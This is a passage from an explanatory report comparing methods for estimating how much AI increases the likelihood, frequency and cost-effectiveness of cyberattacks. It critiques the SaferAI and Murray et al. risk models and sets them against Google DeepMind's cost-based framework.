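Multiplying the changes in likelihood of success, number of attacks and damage per successful attack gives a rough figure for the change in total harm. If AI makes attacks 2.3 times as likely to succeed and 1.5 times as common, with the same damage each time, total harm is about 3.5 times as large. There is no formula for target uplift, so the researchers compared matching attacks on small and large victims.

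The nine modelled scenarios ranged from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. The AI of late 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of them, most of all in amateur phishing. Expected harm fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrow ranges. An AI that solved every task in the tests raised expected harm further.

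No single factor explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any scenario, partly because the simulated experts expected more attacks to attract the police. Evidence on target uplift was mixed. In the ransomware scenarios, AI drew more groups to small companies but few to large ones. In the infrastructure scenarios, the number of attackers grew faster for large facilities, but the number of successful attacks grew faster for small ones.

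The paper's summary lists Execution (running hostile code), Impact (such as encrypting the victim's files) and Initial Access (getting into the network) as the attack steps with the largest gains. The detailed results add moving between machines and gaining higher privileges. Initial Access was among the largest contributors in many scenarios but had a negative share in others.

Uplift in seven of nine scenarios is also weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so it is unsurprising that most showed uplift. In addition, most of the estimates came from simulated experts.

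The ranges are also very wide. For ransomware attacks on small companies with current AI, the simulated experts' estimates of yearly damage run from $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, though they think the results can help set priorities. Even that use calls for caution, because the same step can rank near the top in one scenario and have a negative share in another.

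Readers can also go wrong by comparing figures that the researchers calculated differently. For the same scenario, the paper gives a 6.4% chance of success without AI and a most likely value of 1.6% with current AI. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the most likely value for each step, while the 1.6% is the peak of a lopsided distribution from 100,000 simulated attacks. The 1.6% may also count the victim's payment as a step, which the 6.4% does not. Comparing the two directly would therefore wrongly suggest that AI cuts the chance of success by three-quarters. A fairer comparison with the 6.4% is about 11%, the result of multiplying the most likely with-AI values for the steps before payment.

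### Steps that usually succeed anyway

SaferAI's rule of leaving out steps with a baseline of 85% or more causes little error if there is only one such step. Raising a step's chance of success from 85% to 100% increases the chance of completing the attack by at most 18%. In the four-step example, the rule would remove the question about step 1 and leave its value at 90%. The estimated ratio for the whole attack would then be 2.2 instead of 2.3.

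However, gains at several omitted steps can add up. The rule also affects any ranking of steps, because a step the researchers didn't ask about can't appear among those with the most uplift.

A bigger problem arises when AI brings in weaker attackers. Suppose that, in the two-step attack above, the ten skilled attackers had passed step two 90% of the time without AI. The rule would fix that step at 90% for everyone. With 40 people passing step one, the model would predict 36 completed attacks. But if the 30 novices still succeed only 20% of the time and the skilled attackers stay at 90%, the true number is 15. Organisers should apply the rule separately to each type of attacker, because a step that is easy for the usual attackers may stop newcomers.

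The rule also assumes that AI doesn't make an easy step harder. An AI that sets off alarms could lower the chance of success from 95% to 80%, which would matter more than many of the gains the panel is asked about. Before leaving a step out, the organisers could quickly ask whether AI might make that step less likely to succeed.

### Measuring cost instead of success

If AI cuts the work on a step from 20 days to five but the chance of success stays at 95%, all three measures of uplift show no effect. SaferAI would count the time saved under the number of attempts, if the experts thought of it, but the results wouldn't show which step AI had sped up.

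In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a measure based on the time and money an attack takes. They argue that the main danger is a steep fall in the time, money or skill needed for stages that used to require a lot of it. They asked ten of Google's security experts to consider 13 major attacks since 2010, including WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each phase, the experts estimated the working days and money that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat the attack without AI. Any phase that took at least 10% of the total counted as a bottleneck.

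Preparing the malware and other tools was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. SaferAI's ransomware model has steps for both kinds of work but sets their chance of success at 100% for every level of AI, so AI's help with them can show up only in later steps or in the number of attempts. The two methods can therefore point defenders to different parts of the same attack.

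The cost-based method doesn't yet provide a figure for uplift. The experts estimated costs only without AI. To judge what AI might save, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 security challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 30% on malware development and 11% on gathering information. They propose a "cost differential score", but they published success rates and a shaded chart of possible savings, without estimating the days or dollars saved. An AI with a 30% success rate may save less than 30% of the cost, because it may solve only the quick tasks and someone has to check its work. A panel could fill this gap by estimating the working days for each phase with and without AI.

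Cost estimates also depend on whose costs they measure. Rodriguez and colleagues valued labour at $500,000 a year, whereas Murray and colleagues assumed about $30,000 for a Russian cybercriminal. Suppose an attack requires 20 days of work and $10,000 of purchases. With 250 working days in a year, the labour is worth $40,000 at the higher rate, or 80% of the total cost, and $2,400 at the lower rate, or 19%. An AI that saves labour would therefore look far more important at the higher rate.

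In a companion paper, Murray and colleagues say they put more weight on likelihood because it may apply across more kinds of risk. It also identifies steps that are cheap to try but usually fail, which a cost measure can miss. But the two measures can work together, since dividing the average cost of an attempt by its chance of success gives the cost of each completed attack. Suppose an attempt at the four-step attack costs $5,000 without AI and $3,000 with it:

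Without AI: $5,000 ÷ 0.108 ≈ $46,000

With AI: $3,000 ÷ 0.251 ≈ $12,000

The cost of a completed attack falls to just over a quarter of what it was, although the chance of success rises by a factor of only 2.3. The average cost has to include failed attempts, many of which end early and cost little. If AI gets more attackers past the first steps, they spend more time on the later ones, which offsets part of the saving.
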